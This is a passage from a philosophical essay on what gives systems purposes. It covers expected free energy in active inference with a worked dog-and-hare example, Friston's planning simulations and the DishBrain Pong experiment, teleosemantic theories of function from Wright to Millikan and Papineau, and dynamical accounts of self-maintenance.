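They also leave open where real organisms belong. *E. coli* combine information from several senses and adjust to regularities in their surroundings, so perhaps no living thing is as simple as the first creature. If experiments showed that bacteria seek out information to plan later movements, Corcoran and colleagues would count them as cognitive. They concede that there may be no sharp boundary between cognition and simpler kinds of regulation, only a gradual change.

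### Expected free energy and a worked choice

A system that compares futures needs a way to score them. Variational free energy measures how well a model fits observations that the system has already made, so it can't do this alone. Active inference adds expected free energy, which scores a course of action, or policy, before the system takes it. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, write it as the sum of two terms, risk and ambiguity. When the system's preferences concern what it will observe, the score for a policy π is

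G(π) = D[q(o | π) ‖ c(o)] + Σₛ q(s | π) H[p(o | s, π)]

Here q(o | π) is the probability the system assigns to an outcome if it follows the policy, and c(o) is the preference distribution. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, so it is high when the predicted outcomes differ greatly from the preferred ones. In the second term, H is entropy. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the outcome would be, on average, even if the system knew the hidden state. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity, because what the system sees then depends closely on what is in the room. The system favours policies with low scores.

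The preference distribution looks like a prediction, but it does not have to be accurate. Da Costa and colleagues call it an "optimism bias" in the agent's model, which gives preferred sensations a high probability whether or not they are likely to occur. The agent "expects" these sensations in the parent's second sense of the word, which is to demand them.

An invented example shows how the two terms trade off. A dog is hunting a hare that is either in a wood or gone, and its model gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The dog will either smell hare or not, and its preference distribution gives 0.9 to smelling it and 0.1 to smelling nothing. It has two options:

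- Act A is to go to the edge of the wood, where it will smell the hare if the hare is in the wood and will smell nothing if the hare has gone.
- Act B is to go back to the hare's old resting place, where some scent lingers. There the dog has a 0.8 chance of smelling hare, wherever the hare is now.

For act A, the dog predicts scent with a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.511 nats. The ambiguity is zero, because the hare's location determines what the dog will smell. For act B, the dog predicts scent with a probability of 0.8, which is close to the preferred 0.9, so the risk is only 0.044 nats. But the ambiguity is 0.500 nats, because knowing where the hare was would not help to predict the smell. The table gives these scores and those for a dog with a stronger preference for scent.

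| Preference for scent | Act | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A, edge of the wood | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.90 | B, old resting place | 0.044 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| 0.95 | A, edge of the wood | 0.830 | 0 | 0.830 |
| 0.95 | B, old resting place | 0.140 | 0.500 | 0.640 |

(The totals come from unrounded figures.)

At 0.90, act A has the lower score, so the dog goes to the wood. Smelling nothing has a surprisal of 2.30 nats under its preference distribution, and the dog accepts a one-in-two chance of that surprise when it could have had a one-in-five chance.

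A dog that minimised only its expected surprisal would return to the resting place (act B), enjoy the old scent and learn nothing about the hare, because the average surprisal of the outcomes is 0.545 nats for that act and 1.204 nats for going to the wood (act A). Act A is chosen because it has the lower expected free energy, which is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is expected surprisal minus the entropy of the predicted outcomes, and ambiguity is the part of that entropy that would remain if the state were known. Their sum equals expected surprisal minus information gain, which is the information that the outcome carries about the state. Going to the wood would settle a question with two equally likely answers, so its information gain is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and its expected free energy is 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511 nats. Act B has no information gain, so its expected free energy is 0.545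 nats. "Planning against future surprise" is therefore a slightly loose description of the theory, and critics dispute whether the free energy principle justifies subtracting information gain at all.

When the preference for scent rises to 0.95, the surprisal of smelling nothing rises to 3.00 nats, and the dog goes to the resting place. The dog's choice changes at a preference of about 0.91, although its beliefs about the hare, the wood and the results of its actions stay the same. If the dog had no preference (0.5 and 0.5), act A would score zero and act B 0.693, and the dog would act only to find out where the hare was. The surprises the dog accepts therefore depend on its preference distribution.

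Da Costa and colleagues turn the scores into probabilities with a function that gives policies with lower scores a higher probability, and the agent takes the most probable action. In its basic form, this function gives act A a probability of only 51 per cent when the preference is 0.90. Another parameter, which they relate to confidence and the brain chemical dopamine, can make the choice more decisive.

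### Reactive, "sentient" and intentional behaviour

Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, use this framework to rank behaviour at three levels. Reactive behaviour, such as that of a thermostat or a simple reflex, realises a set point or a predicted sensation without anticipating what will follow. A system showing "sentient" behaviour models what it would sense if it acted, and so plans by expected free energy. Intentional behaviour is directed at a particular hidden state of the world, which may be many steps away. Friston and colleagues suggest that insects might show sentient but not intentional behaviour, and that mammals might show intentional behaviour.

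Friston and colleagues choose these definitions so that modellers can apply them to generative models, and they leave open whether a similar treatment could ever cover felt experience. An insect could be "sentient" in their sense without feeling anything. They do not keep strictly to this sense in their conclusion, where they describe sentient agents as "aware of the consequences of their actions", though the definition does not require awareness.

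Their reactive class also includes programs that choose actions from a lookup table. In a simple kind of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), the table lists a value for every action in every state, and the program takes the action with the highest value. These values can reflect rewards that arrive much later, because learning passes value back from later states to earlier ones. A program with a good enough table might therefore act far-sightedly without predicting anything when it acts. The steps describe mechanisms, so an observer who saw only the behaviour could place a system on the wrong step, as with the agents that McGregor and colleagues built.

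Sentient and intentional behaviour differ in what the system's preferences are about. A dog that prefers the smell of hare could be satisfied by a rag rubbed on a hare, but a dog that prefers the hidden state of having caught the hare would keep looking once it discovered the rag. This partly solves the problem of the warm lamp that satisfies a thermostat while the room stays cold. The dog still has to infer the hidden state from its senses, so a good enough imitation hare would deceive it.

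### Planning backwards from an intended state

Looking far ahead takes a lot of computation. A system with five possible moves at every step has about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 moves. Da Costa and colleagues suggest that a planner can save computation by dropping a policy as soon as its score becomes much worse than the best alternative's, as people seem to do when they meet a large loss partway through a plan. They accept that this alone cannot explain how organisms make very long plans.

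The method that Friston and colleagues call inductive planning starts from the intended state and works backwards. Suppose a dog in a hall is trying to reach the garden. The hall opens onto a kitchen and a cellar, the kitchen onto a porch, and the porch onto the garden. The cellar has no other door. The planner first lists the garden, then adds every place from which the dog could reach it in one move, which is only the porch. It next adds the kitchen, and then the hall. Because the dog is in the hall, the planner stops there and goes back to the previous list, which contained the garden, the porch and the kitchen. The dog's next move must take it to one of these places, which rules out the cellar, so the dog goes to the kitchen. The planner then repeats the procedure from there.

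The planner only checks which places lead to which, without ever comparing whole routes, and a computer can do this very quickly. To rule out a move, the method adds a large penalty to the expected free energy of any policy that leads to an excluded state. The system scores the remaining policies in the usual way, so it can still rank an informative route above an uninformative one.

The method works only if the system knows fairly precisely where it is, which moves are possible and what goal it is pursuing. Friston and colleagues conclude that a baby could not act intentionally by their definition, because it lacks a precise enough model of hidden states.

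### Cultured neurons and simulated players

In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues published an experiment in which neurons growing in a dish learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. Kagan and two of those colleagues, Friston and Adeel Razi, also worked on the 2023 paper, which describes the set-up. Electrodes stimulated some of the cells according to the positions of the ball and paddle. Other electrodes recorded the culture's activity, which a computer used to move the paddle. When the paddle missed the ball, the culture might receive unpredictable noise or the game might restart unpredictably. Short rallies usually appeared after a few minutes of play.

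The researchers chose noise because nobody knows what a dish of neurons would find rewarding, but the free energy principle implies that it should avoid unpredictable input, whatever else it does. They reported the result as evidence of sentience and used the word in their article's title. In 2023, the same journal, *Neuron*, published a response by Fuat Balci and others disputing the claims of intelligence and sentience.

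Friston and colleagues reply that the culture was sentient in the sense that it acted on a model of the consequences of its actions. In that sense, the word implies nothing about feeling. But readers who see "sentience" in the title of a paper about living human or animal cells will normally take it to mean a capacity to feel, and the experiment gives no evidence of that. A more neutral term, such as "predictive behaviour", would have avoided much of the dispute.

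It is also unclear whether the culture was sentient even in the narrow sense. To support that claim, Friston and colleagues simulated the experiment. A ball bounced at 45 degrees around a 5-by-6-unit box, and the agent controlled a paddle one unit wide. The agent received 30 on-or-off signals, one for each position in the box, and all 30 became random whenever it missed. It received no rewards and at first had no information about how its signals related to the game or what its movements did.

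Over 512 time steps, or about two minutes of simulated play, the agent learned that the states following a miss gave unpredictable signals. The high ambiguity of these states gave them high expected free energy, so the agent began to move in ways that avoided them. After about a minute it produced rallies of one to seven hits. Friston and colleagues note that it did not simply keep the paddle beneath the ball at all times, which is what one might expect a controller of the kind Powers described to do.

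The simulation shows that a planner of this kind can produce short rallies, but not that the neurons produced theirs in the same way. The modellers gave the agent a sequence of 40 hidden states and three possible ways of moving the paddle, whereas nobody gave the culture a model. Ashby's homeostat suggests a simpler explanation. If random stimulation kept changing the connections between the neurons, and predictable stimulation left them alone, the connections would tend to settle into a pattern that returned the ball. Such a network would avoid noise without predicting the results of its actions. To decide between the explanations, an experimenter would have to put a culture in a situation where a planner and such a network would behave differently.

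Friston and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning cannot explain sentient or intentional behaviour. Their simulations do not establish this, because they compared one active inference agent with another, not with a reinforcement learner. A critic could treat the absence of noise as a reward and ask why a program that learned from that reward could not produce the same rallies.

The researchers then made the game harder by changing the box to 8 units wide and 4 high. The ball came back sooner and could travel further sideways, so the player had to start moving earlier. The original agent took about twice as long to learn, and its rallies never exceeded four hits. The researchers also tested an agent with inductive planning, and set hitting the ball as its intended state. It managed rallies of four to six hits after about a minute and played fluently after about three minutes. Because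 the cultures had never played this well, Friston and colleagues concluded that their behaviour might be sentient but was not intentional.

In another test, an agent explored a maze of black and white squares while sensing only the colour of the square it was on. It expected to be on white, so black squares were surprising, rather like a shock to the foot. The agent had no destination for 256 steps, but the information gain from unexplored squares was enough to make it visit every location before returning to any.

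The modellers then gave the agent a target. With a mild preference for white squares (equivalent to a probability of about 0.73), it took a short cut across a black square. With a strong preference (about 0.98), it followed a path of about 20 steps that avoided black squares. As with the dog and the hare, changing only the preference changed which surprises the agent accepted.

The last test was a version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves pieces between pegs to reach a set arrangement. This version had four coloured balls, three towers and 360 possible arrangements. Two agents attempted the same 100 problems, with up to 12 moves per problem. Both had already learned how the balls could move, and both used expected free energy to evaluate only their next move. The agent with inductive planning solved every problem, including some that needed eight moves or more. The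 other agent solved only those that needed four moves or fewer.

The agent without inductive planning got as far as it did by preferring arrangements that looked more like the target. This stops working when the solution requires moving away from the target before getting closer, much as a dog may need to leave the last patch of scent to find the next one.

### Planning for an end and having one

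Temporal depth explains some purposes that the cybernetic view could not easily explain. In the worked example, the dog has no preference for the edge of the wood, but it goes there because it predicts that it will learn where the hare is. Planning has made reaching the edge a new, subordinate end. In the Tower of Hanoi, too, working backwards from the target produces a series of intermediate arrangements to aim for, which no modeller has to specify.

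A deep model also helps explain why Scheffler's cat crouches at an empty mousehole. Powers could already say that the cat had a reference for catching a mouse. A deep model connects that reference to the crouching. The cat may prefer both mouse and cream, but it is waiting for a mouse because its model predicts that crouching at the hole could lead to a mouse, and makes no such prediction about cream.

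The explanation does not account for the preference distribution itself. Suppose that two dogs have the same model of the wood and plan equally far ahead, but one prefers to smell hare and the other prefers not to, because it was once hurt on a hunt. If the second dog has a preference of 0.05 for scent and 0.95 for none, it will go to the edge of the wood, which has a lower score than the old resting place (0.830 against 2.407). The first dog, with the opposite preference, will go to the resting place. Their models are equally deep, so depth cannot explain why the dogs want different things.

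The Tower of Hanoi results support the same conclusion. Both agents preferred the target arrangement, but the one with inductive planning was much better at reaching it. The other agent failed on longer problems, but it still had an end, since without one it would have had nothing to fail at.

In the harder Pong game, the maze and the Tower of Hanoi, the modellers chose the end by hand. Friston and colleagues compare setting the intended states in Pong to telling a child what others expect of her. But a child can refuse, or can agree because she wants to please her parents, so she already has ends of her own. The simulated agent has no other end that could give it a reason to accept or refuse the instruction, and the end it does have is external in Ayala's terms.

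The easier Pong game is no exception, even though nobody told that agent to hit the ball, because the modellers decided that noise would follow a miss. If noise had followed every hit instead, the same agent should have learned to miss. Its end was to avoid ambiguous states, and hitting the ball was a means to that end only because of the modellers' rules. Friston and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that the agent will "look as if it is playing Pong".

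A system can therefore plan without having a purpose of its own. A self-driving car may predict what its sensors would register on several routes, choose one and turn back if the road is closed, but the passenger picked the destination. A defender of active inference could reply that an organism is different because no modeller sets its preferences. That may be right, but the organism would then differ in where its preferences come from rather than in how far ahead it plans, and the origin of preferences is a separate problem.

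It is also not obvious that a system must plan to have a purpose. A newborn that turns its head towards a touch on the cheek and starts to suck seems to be trying to get milk, though it may have no model of what its movements will lead to. If purpose requires planning, this behaviour has no purpose, and neither does the regulation of water in the blood, which Nagel took as his standard example. Defenders of temporal depth often claim only that it separates an advanced kind of goal-directedness from simpler kinds. The newborn could then have a purpose before it was able to plan, but something other than planning would have to explain why its purpose is to get milk.

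## The teleosemantic view that purpose comes from a history of selection

A newborn turns its head towards a touch, perhaps without predicting anything. Among its ancestors, babies that turned and sucked got more milk than those that did not, and more of them survived to have young. Some philosophers think this history gives the movement a purpose. On their view, it is for getting milk because getting milk is the reason babies still do it.

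Teleosemantics is a theory of representation that the philosopher Ruth Millikan and others developed in the 1980s. It starts from an account of what organs and behaviours are for, and uses it to explain how an inner state can represent something. Some inner states represent how things are, and others represent what the system is to bring about. The second kind are the candidates for goals.

### Why the heart is for pumping

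A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. The noise helps doctors, but few people would say that hearts are for making it. In 1973 Larry Wright, the philosopher who wrote about the plankton, proposed a formula that explains the difference. In the version of 1976, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* sets out, the function of X is Z if and only if

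- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it does Z.

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because the pumping kept their ancestors alive, whereas the noise made no difference to their survival.

Wright wanted the formula to cover both tools and organs, and to suit both creationists and Darwinians, so he left open how doing Z explains the presence of X. This made the formula too broad. If a man grips an electrified pole and the current prevents him from letting go, his grip continues because it conducts the current, so the formula makes conducting electricity the function of his grip. Wright accepted this counterexample and added that Z must be some kind of benefit. The formula also seems too narrow, because a stopped heart does not pump even though pumping is still its function.

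Most of Wright's successors defined function in terms of selection. According to Karen Neander's 1991 definition, an organ's function is whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors pass on their genes, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. Philosophers call this a selected effect. The stopped heart keeps its function because it depends on what earlier hearts did. The man's grip has no function because it has no such history. Some philosophers count only recent selection, because a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying, even though its distant ancestors flew.

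A thing's function need not be what it usually does. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, though that is what they are for. Success would be extremely surprising under a model fitted to what usually happens to sperm, with a surprisal of 18.4 nats if one sperm in 100 million succeeded.

### Signs and their users

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Other monkeys run into the trees when they hear a leopard call, look up at an eagle call and look down at a snake call. In Millikan's terms, the monkey that calls is the producer of a sign and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. On her theory, the meaning of a sign depends on its consumers. Looking up has helped monkeys when there was an eagle overhead, so the call means that there is an eagle. It would still mean this if clouds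 and aeroplanes caused most eagle calls. As Papineau notes, a false alarm only makes a monkey glance up, while a missed eagle can kill it.

The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its muscles. Either way, a simple sign has two kinds of content. In *Teleosemantics and the free energy principle*, Mann and Pain (2022) call these descriptive and directive. The descriptive content is what must be true for the consumer's response to succeed, and the directive content is the effect that the consumer is to bring about. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beavers nearby dive for cover. The descriptive content of the splash is that there is danger, and its directive content is that the beavers get to safety.

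Fred Dretske, another founder of teleosemantics, began with the information that a sign carries. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as nothing else makes it ring. If squirrels also rang doorbells, the ringing would no longer indicate this. For Dretske, a representation is a state that has the function of indicating something, and learning can give a state that function. Suppose a state occurs in a rat's brain only when there is food behind a door. If the rat gets fed whenever it pushes the door in that state, learning will make the state a cause of pushing because the state indicates food.

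Dretske emphasised learning because of a puzzle about bacteria. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down towards mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake, but if the magnets' function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Dretske argued in 1986 that the puzzle doesn't arise for an animal that can keep learning new cues for the same thing, because its inner state then can't stand for any fixed list of cues. Barry Loewer objected that the list is fixed once the animal dies. Dretske later accepted that a state can represent something without learning, but he still required learning for the kind of content that explains behaviour, which means that no inner content could explain a newborn's first search for milk.

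### What the frog is after

A frog snaps at small, dark things that move past it. These are usually insects, but it snaps just as readily at a pellet. Whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake depends on what the frog's brain state represents, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot settle this. If flies and small, dark, moving things nearly always occurred together in the frog's evolutionary past, its visual system could have the function of detecting either.

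The usual reply is that selection depends on causes, so it can distinguish the heart's pumping from its thumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this does not settle the matter, because frogs got fed by detecting small, dark things, so both the detecting and the feeding helped the mechanism to spread.

Millikan argues that the frog's state stands for food, because snapping helped frogs only when there was food to catch. Neander thought that it stands for something small, dark and moving. A frog's visual system cannot respond to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her account, the frog sees the pellet correctly, but a frog with brain damage that snaps at an experimenter's hand or its own leg is misperceiving it.

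Papineau once thought that the content of the frog's prey-detecting state was indeterminate, but he now holds that the state stands for a flying insect. He relies on Neander's idea that each part of an organism has a specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. If blood circulates without oxygen, the fault may lie in the lungs rather than the heart. If a frog catches a fly but cannot digest it, its prey-catching system has still performed its function.

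Neander agreed that selection favoured the mechanism because it got frogs fed, so the dispute matters less for purpose than for perception. Specific functions also help identify which effect in the chain from snapping to reproduction is the purpose. But the purpose of catching insects may belong to a system inside the frog rather than to the frog itself. Papineau doubts that frogs have desires, since separate channels of visual information guide catching prey, avoiding obstacles and escaping threats, and brain damage can remove one of these abilities while sparing the others.

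In 1992 Paul Pietroski invented a case in which the selected end seems to be the wrong one. A mutation enables some of the kimu, a colour-blind species, to detect red, which they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favours the mutation only for this reason. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state that red causes in a kimu represents that there are fewer snorf in that direction. Yet these kimu would eagerly approach a red flag planted among the snorf.

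Papineau replies that the case is less odd than it looks. If the state only ever triggers an escape, it is natural to say that it concerns predators. If it also helped the kimu find apples, teleosemantics could allow that it stands for red. This is a reasonable answer about perception, but a kimu walking towards the flag does not seem to be trying to avoid anything. Wright's plankton are a real case of the same kind, since they follow the light but benefit from something else. Papineau's own idea suggests a better answer. The specific function of the kimu's mechanism could be to reach red things, which would in turn serve the further function of avoiding the snorf.

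### From a selected state to a goal

On Papineau's account, a desire is a part of the mind whose function is to produce whatever would satisfy it. The desire for water has the function of getting water into the body, and it has performed that function once the water is there, even if the stomach is faulty and the water does no good. A desire is therefore a directive representation, an inner state whose function is to make the world match it, and a goal is the outcome that such a state was preserved for bringing about.

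Powers's account left open what makes a cat's reference signal a signal for a mouse. On the teleosemantic view, it is one because states of that kind led earlier cats, or the same cat on earlier days, to catch mice, and persisted for that reason. The signal does not have to resemble a mouse. A thermostat's dial has no such history of its own, even if it plays the same part in a control loop.

### An expectation of 37 degrees

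In an active inference model, a mammal's "expected" body temperature might be a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 37 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. The animal lowers its surprisal by shivering when it is colder and sweating when it is hotter, just as the heating controller did by correcting its error. On the teleosemantic view, 37 degrees is a goal only if selection favoured the expectation because animals that had it stayed close to that temperature and left more young. Something described by the same equation but without such a history has no goal on this view, however steady its temperature.

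If purpose comes from a history of selection, a system can also fail while it minimises surprise. Suppose a brain injury moves the expectation to 34 degrees, and the animal's temperature settles there. Surprisal is then at its minimum under the altered model, but 18 nats above its minimum under the model that selection favoured. A theorist who looked only at the current model would find nothing wrong, while a teleosemanticist would say that the regulator is malfunctioning. A fever that moves the expectation to 39 degrees need not be a malfunction, if selection favoured the mechanism behind it because heat helps to fight infection.

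Mann and Pain question whether a system can so easily fit the equation without having the history. They argue that any system to which the free energy principle applies has a "proper function", Millikan's term for a selected effect. Such a system has a boundary and keeps returning to a limited range of states, partly because of how it acts on its surroundings. Mann and Pain treat its successive stages as ancestors and descendants. A bacterium resembles the bacterium of a minute ago because of what that earlier stage was like. The earlier stage also acted in ways that kept the bacterium going, whereas a drop of ink in water disperses. The present stage exists partly because of those actions, so repeating them is its function.

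They concede that this stretches Millikan's concept almost too far, since a bacterium is not its own offspring. They fall back on the claim that if a thing can acquire functions merely by persisting, these systems have functions. Even then, minimising surprise would not be enough for purpose, because the function would come from the history of persistence, and a system can have a function without having a goal, as antlers do.

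Mann and Pain also point out that Friston and Millikan would still disagree about what such a system is ultimately trying to do. Friston treats reproduction as a means of minimising free energy, whereas Millikan treats minimising free energy as a means of reproducing. A Pacific salmon that swims upstream, spawns and dies seems to support Millikan's view, because it gives up the states that keep it alive in order to reproduce. A defender of Friston would have to apply the free energy principle to the line of salmon rather than to one fish.

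### Shea's task functions

Many things have functions through selection without steering towards anything, and if correcting error is enough for having a goal, a ball in a bowl comes close to having one. In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea avoids both results by combining the two ideas. A system has what he calls a task function when it produces an outcome robustly, across a range of conditions, and a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised that behaviour. The first requirement is close to Nagel's persistence and plasticity.

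The ball reaches the bottom of the bowl robustly, but neither selection nor learning explains why it does. Selection favoured a stick insect's fixed shape because it hides the insect, but the shape cannot adjust when the insect moves to a bare wall. An octopus that changes its pattern to suit the seabed and a mammal that regulates its temperature plausibly meet both requirements. Shea's account also seems to include the snake in the 1943 classification. The snake strikes too fast to use feedback, but it can hit frogs in many positions, and selection favoured its strike for catching them.

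### Thermostats, breeders and trainers

A thermostat corrects its errors robustly, but its end is external in Ayala's sense because engineers put its parts there. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) finds much the same contrast between artefacts and organisms in Aristotle and Kant. Wright's formula fits the thermostat, whose sensor is there because it registers temperature. However, the engineer chose the sensor because she foresaw what it would do, so its function depends on a purpose she already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory explaining all representation by functions would be circular if those functions depended on someone's thoughts. The thermostat therefore has a function, but it cannot show how purposes first arise.

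One could object that thermostats also have a history of selection. Manufacturers copy designs that work, so the sensor in a new thermostat is there partly because earlier sensors kept rooms warm. This history might give the device a function that does not depend on any particular engineer, but it would not explain a setting of 20 degrees. Millikan's idea of a derived function might. Selection favoured the mechanisms in an octopus's skin for camouflage, and a pattern they produce has the derived function of hiding the octopus on that patch of seabed, even if no octopus has been there before. The setting could similarly derive its function from a mechanism for holding rooms at whatever temperature a household chooses, but the household would still be choosing the goal.

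A tracking dog also owes much of its behaviour to people with purposes. Breeders, however, work by choosing which dogs have puppies. If they favoured dogs that followed trails well, the ability spread because of what it did, whatever the breeders hoped to gain. Similarly, bees have shaped flowers by visiting some more than others, and a biologist can say what the petals are for without knowing what bees think.

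Training works in a similar way within one lifetime. In an example from Mann and Pain, the function of a rat's disposition to press a lever is to produce lever presses, because earlier presses brought food and so made pressing more likely. Rewarding a dog for reaching the person at the end of a trail shapes its tracking in the same way. If the trainer forgets the reward one day, the tracking has still performed its specific function when the dog reaches the person.

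On the teleosemantic view, whether the police dog is trying to find a missing child depends on what its training rewarded. The dog got its reward for reaching the person, whether or not the person was lost, so training preserved the habit of reaching the person rather than rescuing anyone. The police may keep the dog because it finds missing children, which gives it a function in the police force, but no state in the dog needs to have rescue as its goal.

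### Goals that no ancestor had

People want to see television celebrities and buy microwave ovens, which played no part in human evolution. To account for such desires, Garson and Papineau argue in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* that selection also takes place inside a brain. In their example, a rat enters a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One of its neurons responds to red and another to blue, and both connect to a third that causes feeding. The rat gets food only when it tries to eat red things, so the connection from the red neuron survives and the other disappears. Garson and Papineau say that the surviving connection now has the function of causing feeding, because that is why it survived.

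Justine Kingsbury objected that selection needs reproduction, which connections between neurons do not seem to undergo. In her view, someone who considers two hypotheses and keeps one has only sorted them. Garson and Papineau agree that the connections do not reproduce, but they see no reason to require reproduction. They think it is enough that one member of a population outlasts others because of some effect it has.

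That definition may be too broad. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist the waves, but their hardness does not seem to be for resisting waves. Ashby's homeostat kept whichever electrical settings held its magnets near the centre, so those settings might have a function too, even though Ashby chose the limits. Garson and Papineau say that their definition needs qualifications, and one would have to exclude the pebbles but not the neurons.

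Learning also cannot explain a goal that nobody has achieved. Someone might be the first person to want to dance around a magnolia tree with carrots for horns, and selection has had no chance to favour that desire. Nor can selection favour a desire for rain tomorrow because it brings about rain, since wanting rain does not cause it. The most promising reply is that people build such desires from simpler representations that do have suitable histories, much as they build new sentences from familiar words. This reply is harder for Papineau to give, because his early theory assigned content to whole desires. He can allow that people build some desires from parts, but he then has to explain why other desires get their content as wholes.

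Derived functions may help explain the new ends that planning creates. If selection favoured planning because it got dogs fed, reaching the edge of the wood can have a derived function the first time a dog plans to go there. The idea works less well for a hunger striker, because a mechanism that selection favoured for keeping people alive would have to give one of its products the function of making someone refuse food.

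### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that a chance collision of particles produced an exact physical copy of him. This copy, known as Swampman, would talk and behave just as Davidson did. But Swampman has no ancestors, no designer and no past learning, so on the teleosemantic view his heart is not for pumping and he has no beliefs or desires. His body stays at 37 degrees by the same process as Davidson's, but on this view that temperature is not a goal of his, and he is not trying to drink when he first reaches for a glass of water.

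Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that this must be wrong. He imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a perfect copy of his old car, except that its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of fuel. Dretske held that we would have no grounds for calling the gauge broken, because nothing gave it a job to do. This is more persuasive about gauges than about Swampman, who might feel thirsty, and it is hard to see how he could feel thirsty without wanting a drink. Dretske thought that conscious experience also depends on history, so he could reply that Swampman would have no feelings, but this makes the view harder to accept.

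Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary creatures cannot settle what representation is. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water, even if everyone called it that. Likewise, Swampman's states could look exactly like desires and not be desires. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that dismissing Swampman as fictitious does not work, because one can make much the same objection without a fictional creature.

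Swampman would soon acquire functions. Shea writes that such a system, once it starts to interact and learn, "will rapidly acquire task functions". Mann and Pain reach a similar conclusion from the free energy principle. They say that Swampman has no free energy at first, because the probabilities that define it come from the record of his past states, and that he gains both free energy and functions as he persists. But his initial lack of free energy depends on taking the probabilities from that record. If a mechanism in his brain already encodes an expectation of 37 degrees, a theorist can calculate his surprisal relative to that expectation from his first moment.

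If Swampman gains functions over time, the result is less drastic but just as odd. His first reach for the glass has no purpose, while a later one does, even though he moves in the same way and seemingly for the same reason. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, are among those who ground success and failure in an organism's present organisation instead of its past. On that view, Swampman's heart would have a function from its first beat, because his other organs would already depend on it.

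## The dynamical view that purpose begins in self-maintenance

If Swampman's heart has a function from its first beat, that function must come from what his body is doing now. Some philosophers and biologists therefore look for purpose in a system's dynamics, the way its states change over time and affect one another. On the simplest version of this view, a goal is just a state to which a system tends to return. On richer versions, the system must also keep itself in existence through its own activity.

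### A goal as an attractor

An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which a system's dynamics carry it from many starting points. Suppose someone pulls a pendulum 10 degrees to one side and lets go, and air resistance makes each swing 80 per cent as wide as the one before. After 20 swings, the pendulum moves only about a tenth of a degree. It ends up hanging straight down, as it would have from 5 degrees or 15, so hanging straight down is its attractor.

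Ashby, who built the homeostat, thought that a pendulum coming to rest differs from an animal's behaviour only in scale. Nave (2022) explains in *Every body's gotta eat* that Ashby wanted to remove purpose from biology, and did so by equating survival with stability. On this view, an organism survives as long as certain essential variables, such as its temperature, stay within limits. Nave regards Friston's advice to avoid surprises as a revival of this idea.

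Other theorists have used attractors to explain goals rather than to dismiss them. An attractor can shape behaviour without a later event causing an earlier one and without an inner picture of the goal, even when the goal is out of reach. Barandiaran and Rama give the example of a migrating bird that still heads for its breeding ground after climate change has made the place unfit for breeding.

However, a pendulum that does not come to rest hanging straight down has not failed at anything. It may come to rest at an angle if its string catches on a nail, or settle into a steady swing if a clock mechanism keeps pushing it. In both cases it has reached an attractor of the new arrangement. Barandiaran and Rama point out that if goals were simply attractors, whatever state an agent ended in would count as its goal, so no agent could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be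 to die.

They also note that a goal usually stops motivating someone once they have reached it. A person who has drunk enough stops looking for water. Attractors that form and dissolve could reproduce this pattern, but they would not explain why missing one is a failure.

### Organisation that would collapse if it stopped

*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) gives a richer account that starts from autonomy. It takes its definition of autonomy from enactive cognitive science, which traces the mind back to how living things keep themselves alive. A system is autonomous when its processes form a network in which each process enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. The network is also precarious, because each process would break down without this support.

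A bacterium's enzymes, for example, release energy from food, and the cell uses that energy to build more enzymes and repair its membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes together, so if it tears badly, they drift apart and the repairs stop. An observer can call this a failure without applying an outside standard, because the bacterium's other processes needed an intact membrane. By contrast, no part of the pendulum depends on the pendulum coming to rest.

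Barandiaran and Rama explain the functions of organs in the same way. The heart is for pumping blood because the liver, lungs and veins depend on the blood it pumps, and the veins and lungs help to keep the heart going. The needs of the other organs also determine how fast it should pump. On Barandiaran and Rama's view, a heart preserved in a jar has lost its function because nothing depends on it any longer, whereas on the selected-effects view it is still for pumping.

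Some who describe organisms as self-producing still doubt that biology needs the language of purpose. *Living systems* compares the enactive approach with the biologist Humberto Maturana's "autopoietic" (self-producing) approach, which answers this question differently. A sceptic can accept that a torn membrane kills the bacterium and still ask why its death is a failure. Mutual dependence shows what the bacterium needs to continue, but a further step is needed to show that continuing is its purpose.

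### Acting before the limit

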